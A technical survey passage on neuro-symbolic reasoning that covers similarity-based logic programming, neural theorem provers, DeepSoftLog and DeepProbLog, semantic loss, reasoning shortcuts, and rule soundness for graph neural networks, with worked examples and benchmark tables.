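Fuzzy logic programming had approximate matching, and theorems about it, well before neural theorem provers. In *Approximate reasoning by similarity-based SLD resolution*, Sessa (2002) modified SLD-resolution so that different symbols can match to a degree. Her unification, too, fails when the symbols take different numbers of arguments, as *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures* (2017) notes. The degrees are given as input, not trained, and a degree of 0 rules out a match.

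Blandi and Sessa (2004), in *A multi context-based Approximate Reasoning*, give the semantics. For a level λ between 0 and 1, the extended program of level λ contains every variable-free instance of the original facts and rules, plus every clause one can obtain from these by exchanging symbols whose similarity is at least λ. The value of an atom is the highest λ at which the extended program classically entails it. In the family example, with the similarities from before and 0 for all other pairs:

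- At level 0.9, the extended program also contains the grandfather rule with grandpa as its head. It entails grandpa(abe, bart), which therefore has the value 0.9.
- At level 0.4, it also contains father(bart, homer) and parent(homer, abe). These entail grandpa(bart, abe), which has the value 0.4.

According to *Similarity-based Reasoning in Qualified Logic Programming* (Caballero, Rodríguez-Artalejo and Romero-Díaz, 2008), Sessa proved that the answers of her procedure correspond to those of classical SLD-resolution on the extended program. In *A sound and complete semantics for a similarity-based logic programming language*, Julián-Iranzo and Rubio-Manzano (2017) proved soundness and completeness for a similar procedure, which they use in Bousi∼Prolog, an extension of Prolog.

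The procedure is sound and complete, yet it derives with degree 0.4 that Bart is Abe's grandfather. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the procedure computes the values that the semantics defines. The semantics gives 0.4 because it adds the premise that Bart is Homer's father. Each inference from the enlarged set of premises is valid, but the user did not write the added premise, and Blandi and Sessa say that a similarity relation generally changes the meaning of the original program.

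Whether this matters depends on how the similarities were chosen. In Bousi∼Prolog, a person typically enters them by hand and so accepts the extra premises, at least in principle. *Similarity-based SLD resolution and its role for web knowledge discovery* (Loia, Senatore and Sessa, 2004) uses the method to find approximate answers on the web when there are no exact matches, and an answer labelled 0.4 is useful there. In a neural theorem prover, gradient descent sets the similarities, and nobody reviews the extra premises that result.

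The theorems also don't transfer directly to neural provers. Sessa requires min-transitivity, meaning that s(x, z) is at least the smaller of s(x, y) and s(y, z). At any given similarity threshold, symbols then form separate groups, and one can treat each group as a single symbol. Similarities computed from distances usually violate min-transitivity. In the eq example, it would require s(a, b) to be at least 0.7, but s(a, b) is 0.5.

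Without transitivity, the usual algorithms lose completeness even relative to the fuzzy semantics, as *A Transformation-based Implementation for CLP with Qualification and Proximity* (2012) points out. In program 1, for example, the instance "eq(c, c) if p(c)" becomes "eq(a, b) if p(c)" at level 0.7, so the definition gives eq(a, b) the value 0.7 in both programs. The prover finds only 0.5 in program 1 because it binds X to a and never tries c. *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations* (2025) extends such algorithms to more expressive languages.

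### DeepSoftLog

Maene and De Raedt propose four properties that soft unification should have:

- **Well-defined scores.** Logically equivalent programs give every query the same score.
- **Non-redundancy.** Replacing a match between x and z with a detour through y, x to y and then y to z, never raises the score of a proof.
- **Connectedness.** For any two different symbols, there can be a third that is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Grey, for example, can resemble both white and black more than these resemble each other.
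- **Effective optimisation.** The similarity function is differentiable, and every proof of the query can receive a gradient.

Rocktäschel and Riedel's prover has connectedness but violates non-redundancy, since the detour through c in the eq example raised a score from 0.5 to 0.7. With min as the conjunction, min-transitivity would restore non-redundancy but rule out connectedness, because if s(x, y) and s(y, z) are both greater than s(x, z), so is their minimum, which min-transitivity forbids. Min and max also pass a gradient only to the weakest match of the best proof, so a wrong proof that starts out ahead may keep improving while the correct one receives no gradient.

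DeepSoftLog, their alternative, interprets similarities as probabilities. It rewrites father(abe, homer) as the rule "father(V, W) if V ≈ abe and W ≈ homer", and treats each statement such as bart ≈ abe as an independent random fact, true with probability s(bart, abe). A query's score is the probability that the resulting program entails it. The next section explains how to compute such probabilities exactly.

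DeepSoftLog multiplies the similarities of the matches in a proof, so transitivity only requires s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y)·s(y, z). White and grey can then have a similarity of 0.5, grey and black 0.5, and white and black 0.25. Maene and De Raedt prove that a symmetric similarity with s(x, x) = 1 is transitive in this sense exactly when it has the form exp(−d) for some distance d. The kernel in Rocktäschel and Riedel's formula already has this form, so the problem was combining its values with min and max. DeepSoftLog measures distance by the angle between vectors, because random vectors in many dimensions then start out almost maximally dissimilar.

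They also prove that all four properties hold for such a similarity. In the first, "logically equivalent" has to mean equivalent after the rewriting, because the proof treats each ≈ statement as an ordinary fact of the program. The two eq programs are not equivalent in this sense. If a, b and c all have vectors, program 1 derives eq(a, b) only when a ≈ b is true, which has probability 0.5. Program 2 also derives it when a ≈ c and b ≈ c are both true, so its score is at least 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.49), or about 0.75. The theorem is an improvement because it gives the scores a precise meaning, but they still depend on how the original program is written.

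It also doesn't make a high score evidence that the original premises entail the conclusion. Whenever abe ≈ bart has a positive probability, so does the false conclusion about Bart. DeepSoftLog does, however, let programmers choose which symbols have vectors. If a programmer gives vectors to grandpa and grandfather but leaves abe and bart as plain constants, grandpa(abe, bart) still gets its score, while grandpa(bart, abe) gets 0 because an identity test blocks the false proof regardless of training.

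### What the provers miss

Approximate matching preserves all exact proofs, but the limits on the search exclude some. The depth limit cuts off long derivations, and the ban on reusing a rule can block short ones too. Suppose the Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in France and France is in Europe, and a single rule makes "located in" transitive. Deriving that the Louvre is in Europe takes two applications of that rule, so the prover can reach the conclusion only by an approximate match.

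Training can only find rules that have the shape of a template. If it misses a rule, the user also misses the conclusions that rule would have given. Strictly speaking, this isn't logical incompleteness, because the facts didn't entail the rule.

The search limits exist because soft matching takes a lot of computation. Since nearly every match succeeds, a rule with two atoms in its body has a proof for every pair of facts. On the Countries benchmark, a small knowledge base with 1,158 facts, one such rule produces about 1.3 million proofs per query. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2018) proposed keeping only the most promising proofs. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) presented the full version, the greedy prover.

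For each subgoal, the greedy prover looks up the few facts whose vectors are nearest and ignores the rest. This is exact for a query that a single fact answers, because only the best match counts, but it can fail in longer proofs. If the prover keeps three facts per subgoal and Abe has four sons, father(abe, Z) matches four facts equally well. The prover may drop father(abe, homer), and then it can't find the exact proof that Abe is Bart's grandfather. The prover uses a similar shortcut to choose rules. Minervini and colleagues report that the prover recovered valid proofs in their experiments, but they have not proved that it always does.

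The greedy prover also takes text as input. It turns a sentence that mentions two known entities into a fact whose predicate is the wording between them, and represents that wording by the average of its word vectors. An average ignores word order, so "is the father, not the brother, of" and "is the brother, not the father, of" get the same vector. Their similarity is exactly 1, so the prover would accept one for the other even at the strictest threshold.

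*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) introduced the conditional prover, which replaces the fixed list of rules with a small network that computes a few candidate rules from the predicate of the current goal. The prover therefore doesn't have to try every rule on every goal.

### Benchmark results

The task in Countries is to predict which of five regions each of 20 test countries lies in. In version S1, the prover can look up each country's subregion. S2 removes that information, so the prover has to rely on neighbouring countries, and S3 also removes the regions of many neighbours. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, which is 100 when every true atom scores higher than every false one. ComplEx, the baseline, scores facts directly from vectors without proofs.

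| System | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 99.4 | 88.0 | 48.4 |
| Neural theorem prover | 90.8 | 87.4 | 56.7 |
| The same, trained jointly with ComplEx | 100.0 | 93.0 | 77.3 |
| Greedy prover | 100.0 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| Conditional prover | 100.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| DeepSoftLog | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |

The original prover did poorly when trained alone, and its results on S3 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. On Kinship, a set of family relations, it ranked the correct fact first in 48% of cases, compared with 70% for ComplEx. Rocktäschel and Riedel attribute the poor performance to the difficulty of learning good vectors from unification alone. Training the prover jointly with ComplEx, so that both shape the same vectors, raised the Kinship figure to 76%.

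Maene and De Raedt tested their explanation for DeepSoftLog's lead by restoring min and max, and its result on S2 fell from 97.7 to 23.7. The drop probably overstates their effect, since the original prover also uses min and max and reaches 87.4 on the same task. The training settings must account for some of the difference. DeepSoftLog also needed search limits in these experiments, with a maximum depth of 2 or 3 and at most four branches per step, so its results don't come from complete inference either.

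None of these numbers measures validity. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can reach 100 while giving every false atom 0.89 and every true one 0.9. The correct answers in S2 and S3 are not entailed by the facts. A country usually lies in the same region as its neighbours, but Egypt, which is in Africa, borders Israel, which is in Asia. The benchmark measures how well provers guess missing facts, and they have become good at it.

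### A neural theorem prover as a plan verifier

The term "neural theorem proving" has since come to refer to a different kind of system. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) uses it for language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, that write proofs in Lean for an exact checker to verify. Differentiable provers are still used as components, sometimes accompanied by strong claims.

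*AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) describes an agent that plays a role-playing game, using a language model to propose subgoals and a neural theorem prover to verify them. The prover works from a "world model", a set of Horn clauses that the agent extends when an action turns out badly. Shahid and Rothe write that the prover gives "a provable guarantee of a plan's validity" with respect to this world model. An exact backward chainer could give such a guarantee, but their prover matches symbols by the similarity of their vectors and returns a score. They state neither a theorem about the scores nor a threshold for accepting a plan. They also retrain the vectors as the agent learns new rules, so the verdict on a plan could change even if the rules it depends on stay the same.

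Their own example contains an invalid step. After the agent burns itself, it learns these two clauses:

```
causes_damage(X)  if  is_harmful(X)
is_harmful(fire)
```

When the agent next plans to approach the fire, the prover is supposed to derive causes_damage(agent) from these clauses, but they entail causes_damage(fire). To derive causes_damage(agent), the prover would need is_harmful(agent), which it can get only by matching agent with fire. The conclusion that the plan is dangerous happens to be sensible, but the derivation treats the agent as a kind of fire. Shahid and Rothe add that the prover would return a score near 0 because the outcome is bad, and that this score leads to the plan's rejection. In the provers described above, a score near 0 means that no good proof exists, so the danger has not been established.

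The experiments do support a weaker claim, that the prover is a useful filter. Across four language models, each playing ten quests three times, the full system completed every quest, 60% of them on the first try. Without the prover, it completed about 92%, but only 22.5% on the first try. With the prover and a fixed set of rules that the agent could not extend, first-try success was 8.3%, so checking plans against an incomplete world model was of little use. Shahid and Rothe did not compare their prover with an exact one. That comparison would be easy to run, since the world model already consists of Horn clauses, and would show whether soft matching helps the agent or only removes the guarantee.

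## Exact logical inference on top of neural predictions

DeepSoftLog, from the previous section, turns similarities into probabilities of facts and uses exact logic for the rest. The same design works without similarities. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of basic facts, such as whether an image shows a 3, and ordinary rules determine what follows. As in Prolog, two symbols match only if they are identical, and only the facts are uncertain.

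### From proofs to a probability

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can carry probabilities. A standard example concerns an alarm that goes off in a landslide or an earthquake, and Mary, who calls if she hears it:

```
0.1 :: landslide
0.2 :: earthquake
0.5 :: hears_alarm(mary)
alarm     if  landslide
alarm     if  earthquake
calls(X)  if  alarm and hears_alarm(X)
```

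The three facts are independent. Each choice of which facts are true defines a possible world, which contains those facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds that contain it. Mary calls in the three of the eight worlds where she hears the alarm after an earthquake only (0.09), a landslide only (0.04) or both (0.01), so the exact probability that she calls is 0.14.

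Listing all worlds is impractical, because n facts give 2ⁿ of them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, and Maene and De Raedt describe a shorter route:

1. **Find all proofs.** Backward chaining finds two proofs of calls(mary), one from earthquake and hears_alarm(mary), the other from landslide and hears_alarm(mary).
2. **Join them with "or".** The resulting formula is true in exactly the worlds where Mary calls.
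3. **Compile the formula.** An equivalent formula is "hears_alarm(mary) and (earthquake or (not earthquake and landslide))". The two sides of its inner "or" can't both be true, and the parts of each "and" share no facts.
4. **Evaluate it.** It is now correct to replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication, which gives 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14.
5. **Differentiate it.** The result is a polynomial in the three probabilities. Its derivative is 0.45 with respect to earthquake and 0.4 with respect to landslide.

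Without step 3, one would add the two proofs' probabilities, 0.10 and 0.05, to get 0.15. This double-counts the world with both an earthquake and a landslide. If all three facts were certain, the sum would be 2.

Suppose a network reads a seismograph and outputs the 0.2 probability of an earthquake, and a training example records that Mary called. The loss is −ln 0.14, or about 1.97, and its derivative with respect to the network's output is −0.45/0.14, or about −3.2. Backpropagation carries this derivative back to the network's parameters, so the network learns to detect earthquakes with phone calls as the training signal and needs no labelled seismograph readings.

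Manhaeve and colleagues use the same method to train a network to read handwritten digits, using only their sums as labels. Suppose the network gives the first image in a pair a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. The probability that the digits add up to 1 is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probabilities of the two proofs can be added because each image shows only one digit, so the proofs cannot both hold.

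### Keeping only some of the proofs

*Scallop* (2023) describes a Datalog-style language that attaches a tag to every fact and combines the tags as it applies the rules. The same program can compute truth values, probabilities or gradients, depending on the tags. To save time, Scallop can keep only the k most probable proofs. With k = 1, the alarm program keeps only the proof from the earthquake and gives calls(mary) a probability of 0.10.

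If the program contains no negation, any subset of the proofs gives a lower bound on the query's probability. The query is true in every world where one of the remaining proofs holds, so dropping proofs can only remove worlds from the total. A system that accepts conclusions with a probability of at least 0.12 would wrongly reject calls(mary) if it kept one proof, but it would never accept a conclusion whose exact probability is below 0.12. Adding up the probabilities of overlapping proofs can exceed the exact probability, so with a threshold of 0.145, the sum of 0.15 would lead to a wrong acceptance.

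Negation can turn the lower bound into an upper bound. The exact probability of an alarm is 0.28, so the rule "quiet if not alarm" gives quiet a probability of 0.72. If the program drops the landslide proof, the computed probability of an alarm falls to 0.2 and that of quiet rises to 0.8.

Dropping proofs also affects training, because the discarded proofs contribute no gradient, as *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) points out. With k = 1, a network that predicts landslides would learn nothing from Mary's call.

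### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use an exact probability as a training penalty. They treat each network output as the probability that one variable is true, and assume the variables are independent. The semantic loss of a constraint is −ln of the probability that the constraint holds. Logically equivalent constraints always have the same loss, whereas most systems of continuous truth values can give them different values. The paper also proves that a few axioms determine the loss function up to a constant factor.

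The two-variable problem from earlier shows the advantage. The clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (x or not y) all hold only if x and y are both true, so the loss is −ln(xy). At (0.2, 0.2), where descent on the earlier loss went to the wrong corner, both derivatives are now −5, and descent raises x and y towards the solution. If we add the clause (not x or not y), the probability that all the clauses hold is 0 everywhere and the loss is infinite, so the loss now distinguishes the unsolvable problem from the solvable one. But writing down xy required knowing that (1, 1) is the only solution, so the hard part is now computing the loss instead of minimizing it.

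Semantic loss can help a great deal when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with the constraint that each image belongs to exactly one class. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that semantic loss covers only propositional constraints, whereas DeepProbLog works with first-order rules.

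Semantic loss applies the constraint only during training; afterwards, the network answers without it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes semantic loss from methods that keep the logic at prediction time. Even a semantic loss of zero on the training data would not guarantee that the outputs satisfy the constraint on new inputs.

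### What exact inference guarantees

A system that keeps exact inference at prediction time has a guarantee for every setting θ of the network's parameters, trained or not:

```
P_θ(φ) = 1           if φ is valid
P_θ(φ) = 0           if φ is a contradiction
P_θ(ψ) ≥ P_θ(φ)      if φ and the program's rules entail ψ
```

The probabilities of the worlds add up to 1 whatever the network outputs, provided its output layer is normalised. A valid formula is true in every world, so its probability is 1. A contradiction is true in none, so its probability is 0. The rules hold in every world, so if φ and the rules entail ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true, and is at least as probable as φ. Training can change the probabilities of the facts, but it can't change these properties. Fuzzy connectives, by contrast, can score a valid formula below 1.

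Rounding consistent probabilities to true or false can still produce a contradiction. Suppose a network assigns probability 1/3 each to an image showing a 1, a 4 or a 7. The sentences "it is not a 1", "it is not a 4" and "it is not a 7" then each have probability 2/3, and "it is a 1, a 4 or a 7" has probability 1. A system that accepts every sentence with probability above 0.5 accepts all four, which cannot all be true. One remedy is to pick a single world, such as the most probable one, and accept only the sentences that are true in it.

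### Reasoning shortcuts

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the network's facts are right. Marconato and colleagues describe a digit reader trained on two examples: images of 4 and 5 labeled with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2 labeled with their sum, 5. A reader that mistakes every 2 for a 3 and every 3 for a 2 still gets both sums right. There are 60 ways to assign digits to the four kinds of image that give both sums correctly (ten for the first pair and six for the second), and all of them have zero training loss. A network that gets the labels right using the wrong concepts has learned a reasoning shortcut.

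Given images of 3 and 4, the reader that swaps 2 and 3 answers 6. It correctly derives 6 from 2 + 4, but the premise that the first image shows a 2 is false.

More data can help in this case. If one network reads every image separately, only the intended reading fits both 4 + 4 = 8 and 2 + 2 = 4. But some shortcuts remain no matter how much data is added. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that confuses the two concepts makes the right decision in every possible scene. If someone reuses it in an ambulance, with a rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians on the road.

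More generally, a theorem shows that when different concepts lead to the same label and the network can represent every function from inputs to concepts, even infinite data does not determine which concepts the network learns. The digit reader avoids this only because it has to treat each image separately and in the same way. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) identifies four factors that matter: the knowledge, the data, the training objective and the network's architecture. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. For instance, if the labels of two images must add up to 3, the constraint still holds when 1 and 2 are swapped.

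Replacing DeepProbLog with semantic loss or continuous truth values doesn't solve the problem because, as *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains, the wrong concepts still give the best possible label accuracy. Labelling the concepts directly helps but is expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider finding an effective remedy that needs little annotation to be an open problem. They also stress that shortcuts do not affect validity, so shortcuts are harmless if one needs only correct labels on familiar kinds of data.

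### The cost of exact counting

If each of n independent variables is true with probability 0.5, the probability of a formula is the number of assignments that satisfy it, divided by 2ⁿ. Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as counting a formula's solutions. This counting problem is complete for #P, the class of counting versions of NP problems. It is at least as hard as SAT, because knowing the number of solutions is enough to tell whether any exist. Compilation doesn't avoid this difficulty, since the compiled formula can be exponentially larger than the original.

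Training needs only the gradient, but Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that exact gradients are as hard to compute as exact probabilities. This is because the derivative with respect to a fact is the query's probability when the fact is true minus its probability when the fact is false. In the alarm example, Mary calls with probability 0.5 if there is an earthquake and 0.05 if there isn't, and the difference is the 0.45 found above. Even approximating a derivative to within a given relative error, with high probability, is NP-hard.

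An obvious way to approximate exact inference is to draw random assignments and check which ones satisfy the formula. Early in training, when most outputs are near 0.5, almost none may satisfy it. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, a random assignment matches it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and without a satisfying sample there is no useful gradient. Sampling becomes easier as the network's predictions become more confident, but in the worst case it works only once the network predicts nearly every variable correctly. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, sampled gradients became accurate after about 700 steps, but those steps had used exact gradients.

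They also measured, before training, how closely several approximations match the direction of the exact gradient. In the table, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The first column covers 120 formulas from a 2021 model-counting competition, and the second covers constraints on object detection for self-driving cars.

| Method | Competition | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling solutions with a SAT solver | 0.784 | 0.955 |
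| Product logic | 0.643 | 0.918 |
| 100 partial solutions chosen to cover the most probability | timed out | 0.691 |
| Gödel logic | 0.092 | 0.191 |
| Sampling 10,000 assignments | 0.035 | 0.006 |

The researchers developed WeightME, the method in the first row. It is unbiased and, under mild assumptions, needs only a constant number of sampled solutions, but finding those solutions is itself NP-hard. In a second experiment, they used the polynomial-time methods to maximise the probability of 33 easier formulas, and none of the methods succeeded consistently within 10,000 steps. Exact solvers can handle all 33, but the researchers had selected the formulas on that basis, so the comparison favours exact methods. It still shows that a polynomial-time approximation can fail on problems that exact inference can solve.

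Inference is easier to approximate without negation, because the list of proofs is then an "or" of "ands", and formulas of this form have an efficient approximation with guarantees. But the list may be too long. A sum of two 15-digit numbers can have around 10¹⁵ proofs, one for each way of splitting the sum into two numbers.

### DeepProofLog

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros et al., 2025) avoids counting worlds by assigning probabilities to the steps of a derivation. At each step, backward chaining finds the possible next goals, a neural network scores them, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the success probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of all derivations that prove it.

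Many derivations reach the same remaining goals, so dynamic programming can compute each goal's value once and reuse it. When there are too many goals for dynamic programming, reinforcement learning trains the network on sampled derivations. The table gives the percentage of sums that are correct when the two numbers being added are written as images of digits. The last row gives the percentage expected from a classifier that identifies 99.07% of single digits correctly.

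| Digits per number | 4 | 15 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProofLog, dynamic programming | 94.0 | 80.8 | 37.8 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| DeepProofLog, reinforcement learning | 93.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5 | 77.1 | timed out | – | – |
| Expected from the digit reader | 92.9 | 75.8 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 0.009 |

The version with dynamic programming took 106 minutes to train at 100 digits, while every earlier system in the comparison exceeded the 24-hour limit. Konathala and colleagues report 28.0% for DeepSoftLog at that length, but with full supervision, whereas Jiao and colleagues used only the sums as supervision. An accuracy of 37.8% on 200 digits corresponds to reading about 99.5% of individual digits correctly, so the errors come from misread images, not the addition.

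On WN18RR, a large network of relations between words, DeepProofLog scored 0.834 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. RotatE, which uses no logic and whose output is DeepProofLog's starting point, scored 0.833. The proofs make the answers easier to inspect but barely improve the score on this dataset.

The prover is still sound, because each step is a resolution step and every completed derivation therefore proves its query from the program, whatever the network's parameters. The success probability, however, measures how likely the prover is to find a proof. Suppose Abe has two sons, Homer and Herb, and the network picks Homer with probability 0.7 when it looks for Abe's child. If all other steps are certain, grandfather(abe, bart) has a success probability of 0.7, even though the premises entail it. A threshold on this probability can make the system incomplete by rejecting entailed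 conclusions. Softmax gives every legal step a nonzero probability, so repeated random attempts would eventually find any existing proof, though perhaps only after a very long time.

### Output layers that satisfy constraints by construction

Some tasks require an output that obeys fixed rules, such as a list of medicines without dangerous combinations. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduces a final layer that gives probability 0 to every output that breaks the rules. The layer multiplies the network's distribution by a compiled version of the rules and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

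For example, suppose a network recommends medicine A with probability 0.51 and medicine B with probability 0.99, independently, but a patient must not take both. The network's most likely output is to prescribe both. After the layer removes that option and rescales the rest, prescribing only B has a probability of about 0.98.

CASPER, the layer designed by Konathala and colleagues, goes through the variables in a fixed order and gives each one the most probable value that the constraints still allow, without computing the whole distribution. Before assigning any values, it derives the consequences of the constraints for earlier variables. For instance, from "if A then C" and "if A then not C" it derives "not A", so it never chooses A and then finds no allowed value for C. Konathala and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the constraints, provided they are satisfiable. Deriving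 these consequences can take exponential time when the constraints tie many variables together.

A valid output may still be a poor one. If CASPER processes medicine A first, it prescribes A, because 0.51 is above one half, and then has to rule out B. In an experiment with routes across a 30-by-30 map from the video game Warcraft II, all of CASPER's paths were valid, but only 12.1% had the lowest possible cost. An unconstrained network's paths were valid in 6.4% of cases and lowest-cost in 5.1%.

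The layer is differentiable, but its guarantee doesn't depend on that. On 12-by-12 maps, adding CASPER to an already trained network made every path valid and 78.3% of them optimal, almost the same as the 78.7% for a network trained with the layer. Removing the layer after training left only 60.5% of the paths valid, slightly fewer than for the network that never had it. The guarantee and nearly all of the improvement therefore come from the exact choice among allowed values at prediction time.

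Satisfying constraints is also different from reasoning soundly. Suppose such a layer outputs a truth value for each of the 27 atoms in the family example, with the three premises as constraints. Its output is always a model of the premises, so every atom they entail, such as grandfather(abe, bart), comes out true. But an atom they don't entail, such as parent(abe, homer), may also come out true. If the system accepts every atom the layer marks as true, it is complete but unsound. DeepProbLog doesn't have this problem, because its worlds contain only the chosen facts and what the rules derive from them.

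## Proving which rules a trained network follows

The guarantee in the previous section's systems comes from symbolic inference that runs after the network. One can also train an ordinary network and then prove a property of the trained network, typically that it follows a certain rule on every possible input.

Most results of this kind concern knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as parent(homer, bart) in which some true facts are missing. A dataset D is any finite set of such facts. Given D, a network N returns the set of facts it predicts, T_N(D), and a Datalog rule r, applied once, returns the set of facts it derives, T_r(D). Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, compare the two sets:

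```
r is sound for N:      T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D)   for every dataset D
r is complete for N:   T_N(D) ⊆ T_r(D)   for every dataset D
```

A rule r is sound for a network N if N predicts everything that r derives, and complete for N if r derives everything that N predicts. The same definitions apply to sets of rules, and a set that is both sound and complete is faithful to the network.

Earlier sections used entailment to assess a network's predictions, whereas these definitions use the predictions to assess a rule. A rule can therefore be sound for a network and still be false. Suppose a network predicts father(x, y) whenever the dataset contains parent(x, y). The rule "father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)" is then sound for the network, but given parent(Marge, Bart), the network will predict that Marge is Bart's father. Proving that a rule is sound for a network shows what the network does, but a person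 still has to decide whether the rule is correct.

To show that the network itself reasons soundly, one needs a set of rules that is complete for it, meaning that the rules derive every prediction the network makes. If a person accepts all of these rules as premises, then the facts and the rules together entail every prediction.

### Monotonic graph networks

A graph neural network turns each constant of the dataset into a vertex and each two-place fact into an edge. Every vertex carries a vector with one entry per one-place predicate. The entry for A at vertex b starts at 1 if the dataset contains A(b), and at 0 otherwise. Each layer then computes a new vector for every vertex v:

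```
new(v) = σ( k + W·old(v) + Σ_c W_c·(sum of old(u) over all c-neighbours u of v) )
```

Here c runs over the edge types, W and the W_c are weight matrices, k is a vector of constants, and σ is an activation function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. After the last layer, the network predicts B(v) if the entry for B at v is at least some threshold.

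Soundness for a network is a claim about infinitely many datasets, but for monotonic networks a finite number of tests can settle it. A graph network is monotonic if all its weights are non-negative and its activation function never decreases as its input grows and never returns a negative number. Adding facts to the dataset can then only raise the numbers in the network, so no prediction ever disappears. The network also ignores the names of constants and depends only on how they are connected. To test a rule, one proceeds as follows:

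1. Take as many constants as the rule has variables.
2. For each way of replacing the variables with these constants, build the dataset that contains only the body of the rule.
3. Run the network on each of these datasets and see whether it predicts the head.

If the network fails a test, the dataset used in that test is a counterexample to the rule. If it passes them all, the rule is sound for the network, because any dataset to which the rule applies contains one of the tested datasets, up to a renaming of constants, and adding the remaining facts cannot remove the prediction.

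Take the rule "B(x) if R(x, y) and A(y)" and a network with one layer, a threshold of 0.5 and a single non-zero weight. The value of B at x is 0.6 times the number of R-neighbours of x that have property A. Up to renaming, there are two datasets to test, because x and y may be different constants or the same one:

```
{R(a, b), A(b)}     value of B at a:  0.6     the network predicts B(a)
{R(a, a), A(a)}     value of B at a:  0.6     the network predicts B(a)
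```

These two runs prove that the network follows the rule on every dataset, including graphs with billions of edges. The rule also accounts for every prediction of B, since the value is 0 when x has no such neighbour.

With a weight of 0.3, the network would fail the first test because it needs two suitable neighbours to reach 0.5. It would then follow a rule with an inequality, "B(x) if R(x, y), A(y), R(x, z), A(z) and y ≠ z". A third neighbour would raise the value without changing the prediction. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* that the same holds for any monotonic network that adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours or takes their maximum, provided the activation function has no upper limit. One can compute from the weights how many neighbours can matter, and from that a finite Datalog program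 with inequalities that derives in one round exactly what the network predicts.

An exact program can then replace the network, but so far it can be computed only in principle. Tena Cucala and colleagues leave a practical procedure to future work. The theorem also limits what these networks can learn. A single round of rules cannot determine whether a path of arbitrary length connects two constants, so no monotonic network of this kind can either.

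Negative weights invalidate the test. Suppose the first network, with weight 0.6, also gives a weight of −0.2 to R-neighbours with a property C. It still passes both tests, because neither dataset contains C. But one such neighbour is enough to make the network break the rule. On the dataset {R(a, b), A(b), R(a, c), C(c)}, the value of B at a is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the network doesn't predict B(a), although the rule derives it.

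Adding conditions to the rule does not make it sound. If the rule requires n neighbours with property A, then 3n neighbours with property C bring the value back to 0. A Datalog rule has no negation, so it can't exclude these neighbours. Therefore, no Datalog rule with B in its head is sound for this network, not even "B(x) if B(x)".

### Accurate networks for which no rule is sound

Morris and colleagues looked for this problem in R-GCNs, a popular type of graph network from 2018 whose weights may be negative. They studied a version that sums the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. They call an output unbounded if adding facts can lower its value without limit, as adding neighbours with property C does above. To prove an output unbounded, they chose properties for the added vertices and a sequence of edge types, then followed their effect through the layers. If the effect on the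 output is negative for even one choice, no Datalog rule with that output's predicate in its head is sound. They tried 1,000 random choices for each network.

Simple rules such as "S(x, y) if R(x, y)" were applied to existing knowledge graphs, and the consequences were added to the data to make the rules easy to learn. The table compares ordinary R-GCNs with networks of the same design in which every negative weight was reset to 0 after each training step. "Rules followed" is the percentage of the added rules that were sound for the network. WordNet is a graph of relations between words, and Freebase covers general knowledge.

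| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Rules followed | Accuracy, non-negative | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, very many consequences added | 99.66 | 0 | 99.67 | 98 |
| WordNet, symmetric relations | 98.95 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Freebase, "S if R" rules | 92.21 | 0 | 97.47 | 54 |
| Freebase, symmetric relations | 94.03 | 0 | 98.11 | 91 |

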